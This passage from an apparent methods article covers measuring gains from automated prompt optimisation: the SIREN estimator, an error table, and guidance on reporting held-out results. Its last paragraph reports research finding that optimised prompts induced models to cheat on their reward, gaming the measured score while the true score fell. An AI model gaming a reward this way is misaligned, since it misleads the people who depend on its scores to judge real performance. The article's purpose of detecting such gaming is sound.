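Here s_k is candidate k's score, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high-scoring candidates. SIREN then calculates the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the other half. It repeats this for ten random splits and averages the results. To get a confidence interval, it randomly reweights the tasks many times, without rerunning the search.

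The result estimates the average score an engineer would get by choosing a candidate at random with these probabilities. In the main experiments τ is 1, so a prompt that scores 0.35 gets only about 1.1 times (e^0.1) the weight of one that scores 0.25. SIREN's estimate is therefore close to the average score of the shortlist, not the score of its best prompt.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with two optimisers, eleven models and four budgets, a total of 176 combinations. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points. The last column shows how often each method correctly determined whether the optimised prompts beat the default.

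| Method | Maths, random search | Maths, DSPy | Law, random search | Law, DSPy | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report the highest score | 3.06 | 1.43 | 1.90 | 1.01 | 109 of 176 |
| Choose on one part, report the score on the other | 1.95 | 1.21 | 2.16 | 1.33 | 121 of 176 |
| SIREN | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 167 of 176 |

This comparison favours SIREN, because errors are measured against the quantity that SIREN is designed to estimate. The other two methods estimate the performance of a single chosen prompt, which is usually higher than the shortlist's average. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target, the average error was 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both gave the correct verdict in 165 of 176 cases. All the methods also used tasks held out from the search, so the small error of the highest score does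 not show that an optimiser's own validation scores are accurate.

SIREN's intervals have a clearer advantage when candidates are nearly tied. In simulations, 95% intervals contained the true value in 93.7 to 96.0% of cases with SIREN's gradual weights, but in as few as 89.8% when each split chose a single winner. The theory assumes a fixed shortlist and a large pool of tasks. It doesn't cover how much the results would vary if the engineer reran the whole search.

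An engineer who plans to use a single prompt needs a different estimate. The simplest way to get one is to choose the prompt first and then measure it on fresh tasks.

### What to report

An honest report gives the scores of the starting and returned candidates on the same held-out tasks, with the same number of runs for each. It gives the difference with a confidence interval and states whether the interval accounts for the choice of tasks as well as the variation between runs, as Fiedler recommends. It should also show the selection-set score next to the held-out score, so that readers can see how much the selection-set score overstates the gain.

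Readers also need to know how many candidates, selection tasks and metric calls the search used, and what rule picked the winner. If the engineer ran several searches, the report should include all of them, not only the best. It should state how many times anyone consulted the held-out scores before the final test. Measuring a small gain takes more held-out tasks than the 64 in Hu and Tang's audit.

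If an LLM judge assigned the scores, the report should name the judge and give its rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers, measured on human-labelled outputs from both the old and the new candidate. Optimisation may have favoured the new candidate because the judge wrongly accepts more of its answers, and error rates measured only on the old candidate's outputs would not show this.

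The report should print the final prompt or program in full. Biddulph and Carroll found that prompts that caused frequent cheating often described the trick in plain language. When a language model removed those instructions, the measured reward fell and the true reward rose. However, they had told that model which trick to look for. A fault in the underlying model also may not appear in the prompt, so reading the text does not replace testing it.
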